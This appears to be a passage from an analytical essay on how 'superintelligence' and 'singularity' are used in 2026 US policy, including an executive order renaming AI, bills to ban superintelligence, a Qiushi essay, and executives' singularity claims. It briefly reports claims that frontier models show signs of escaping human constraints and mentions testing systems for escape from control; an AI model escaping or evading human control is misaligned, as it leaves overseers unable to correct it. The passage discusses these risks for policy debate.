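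Agencies have mostly complied, though not consistently. The State Department describes an initiative on AI supply chains as its flagship effort on Super Intelligence but uses "AI" four times on the same page. The Department of Energy announced research awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, and half of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their names. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads a group that Carter calls the Super Intelligence Force in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) and Giella calls the Super Intelligence Task Force. Vance is a member. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered the state's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

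### One word for a chatbot and a hypothetical mind

The official reason for the new name applies to only some of the systems that the definition covers. According to the order, today's frontier systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence", which reasonably describes a system that solves famous mathematical problems. But the definition covers every system that makes predictions or recommendations for a human purpose, including the spam filter in an agency's email.

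| Definition | How it compares the machine with people | Does a program that ranks job applicants count? |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | greatly exceeds them in virtually all domains of interest | no |
| Hawley and Blumenthal, September 2025 | matches or exceeds them in most domains, and might escape control | no |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | significantly outperforms all of them on essentially all cognitive tasks | no |
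| Sanders and Casar, 23 September 2026 | exceeds them in most domains, or could destroy or disempower them | no |
| Executive order, 29 September 2026 | makes no comparison | yes |

First, people can no longer use the word "superintelligence" to ask whether anyone has built one. Under the order's definition, someone did so decades ago, since Deep Blue made decisions on a virtual chessboard for an objective its programmers had set. Anyone who still wants to ask a federal agency Bostrom's question has to describe the idea at length or hope that the official knows both meanings.

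Readers can also draw false conclusions from the name. Suppose an agency reports that Super Intelligence processed two million benefit claims last year without a serious incident. One reader may conclude that warnings about superintelligence were mistaken. Another may think that a machine cleverer than any human now decides who gets benefits, and be less willing to challenge its errors. Both would be wrong, because the report is about ordinary software. Some officials already accept risk scores without checking them, and the second mistake would make that problem worse.

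Surveys will also become less reliable. If 40 per cent of people told a pollster in 2027 that they supported superintelligence, some would mean a homework helper and others a mind that could govern them. The result would be poor evidence of the strong public buy-in that the Statement requires.

Context helps least in separating two meanings of a word when both come up in the same conversation, about the same companies. It is usually enough, as with a river bank and a bank that lends money, and people managed with "artificial intelligence" as a vague name for both chess programs and chatbots. "Superintelligence" is harder to separate. Giella's article includes a warning from Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, that superintelligence is coming soon and that leaders must not let society be handed over to it. The government uses the word for technology that already exists, and the White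 House has launched a competition for children to explore it.

Conflicting definitions cause less trouble in statutes than in public debate. If Congress passed the Sanders and Casar bill, a judge would apply the bill's definition, not the order's, so the ban could not accidentally cover spam filters. But lawmakers have to persuade voters first, and a proposal to ban superintelligence sounds absurd to someone who has learnt that the word means AI.

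In November 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could even threaten human survival. I. J. Good had described both the explosion and its danger. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

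Qiushi's essay is better evidence than the American order that an official body has considered the idea behind the word, because it takes a position on how likely an intelligence explosion is. The order contains no claim about minds beyond human ability. The essay's warning does not bind Chinese companies, though, or prove that the leadership would slow them down. It may also serve a diplomatic purpose, because a shared danger is an argument for international rules, and Trump had told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

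### The singularity announcements

"Singularity" has not entered law in the same way. The word spread in 2026 mostly because technology executives announced that the singularity had begun. They used its three meanings (accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion) rather loosely.

Musk wrote on X in January that "we have entered the Singularity". He was replying to David Holz, the founder of the image-generation company Midjourney, who had completed more personal coding projects over Christmas than in the previous ten years. Here "Singularity" means accelerating change, and the evidence was one programmer's output over a holiday. Patrick and John Collison, the founders of Stripe, used the word in the same sense with better data, and Clark's lecture to the International Monetary Fund mostly fits that sense too.

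Altman's position is harder to classify. In "The Gentle Singularity", an essay from June 2025, he wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." This combines two readings of the singularity, as an event horizon and as a takeoff. He also called AI's help with AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which fits the core claim of the intelligence explosion. Yet he predicted that 2026 would probably bring systems that could produce novel insights. That forecast came true, although on the strong event-horizon reading nobody past the horizon could make one.

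Demis Hassabis was more cautious and placed humanity in the foothills of the singularity, which implies that he thought it was still to come. The image suggests a climb that gets steeper, which could mean either accelerating change or the start of an intelligence explosion. It doesn't fit well with the idea of the singularity as an event horizon, beyond which the future can't be foreseen, because people in foothills can usually see where they are going.

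The evidence best supports the core claim of accelerating change, at least for AI and mathematics. It gives less support to the strong claim that smooth curves allow precise forecasts. Extending METR's seven-month doubling time from March 2025 would have given a time horizon of a little over seven hours by November 2026, but the best public models reached up to 27 hours. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but the doubling time does seem to have shortened.

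There is also good evidence for the core claim of the intelligence explosion, since AI now does a real share of the work of improving AI. It would become an explosion if each round of improvement produced a larger one, but whether that will happen is still unknown. The event-horizon reading has the least support. Vinge expected the break to come with minds beyond the human level, and no publicly known system has reached that level in all areas.

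An executive who says the singularity has begun may be right if they mean that AI progress is speeding up and that AI is helping to build its successors, though both claims are easier to check when stated without the word "singularity".

### What lawmakers have taken up

The executive order and Newsom's answer to it are only about vocabulary, but the bills go further. Sanders raised the question of whether humans should create minds that surpass their own when he asked in an interview with the Associated Press whether people really want a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control". He said he did not think so. Under his bill with Casar, Congress would decide the question for the United States, and the State Department would seek agreements with other countries.

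However, the sponsors mostly cite danger. Sanders warned of a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, and his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* presented the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". These are strong reasons for a ban until somebody solves the problem of control, but they do not justify a permanent one. If scientists found a way to make a superintelligence safe, the law would still forbid it, and the law's supporters would need another reason, such as the value of self-government.

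The bill's supporters could reply that no law is permanent, because a later Congress can repeal it, and that a ban with an expiry condition invites companies to lobby for a finding that the condition has been met. That is politically sensible, but this leaves the deeper question to whoever has to consider repealing the bill. The Statement comes closer to addressing that question by requiring public buy-in, which treats consent as something people are owed in addition to safety.

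Hawley and Blumenthal avoided it differently, by making danger part of the definition. Their bill is still useful because it would have officials test how close existing systems are to escaping control, and nobody can sensibly decide on a ban without that evidence.

None of these bills deals with human enhancement, although Bostrom's and Vinge's ideas of superhuman intelligence both included enhanced people. The definitions in Congress cover only artificial intelligence, so they would not apply to a person with an implant who outperformed everyone alive. They might apply to a human mind copied into a computer if a court decided that the copy was an AI system. That ruling could also make it a crime to run the copy, which supporters of such copying regard as a person.

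Some state legislators have tried to settle the moral standing of machines in advance. In 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from recognising AI, bodies of water, plants or the weather, among other things, as legal persons. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems "nonsentient". A legislature can decide who may own property or bring a lawsuit, and it already treats companies as legal persons without supposing that they feel anything. But declaring AI systems nonsentient would not change whether they have experiences, which is a question of fact.
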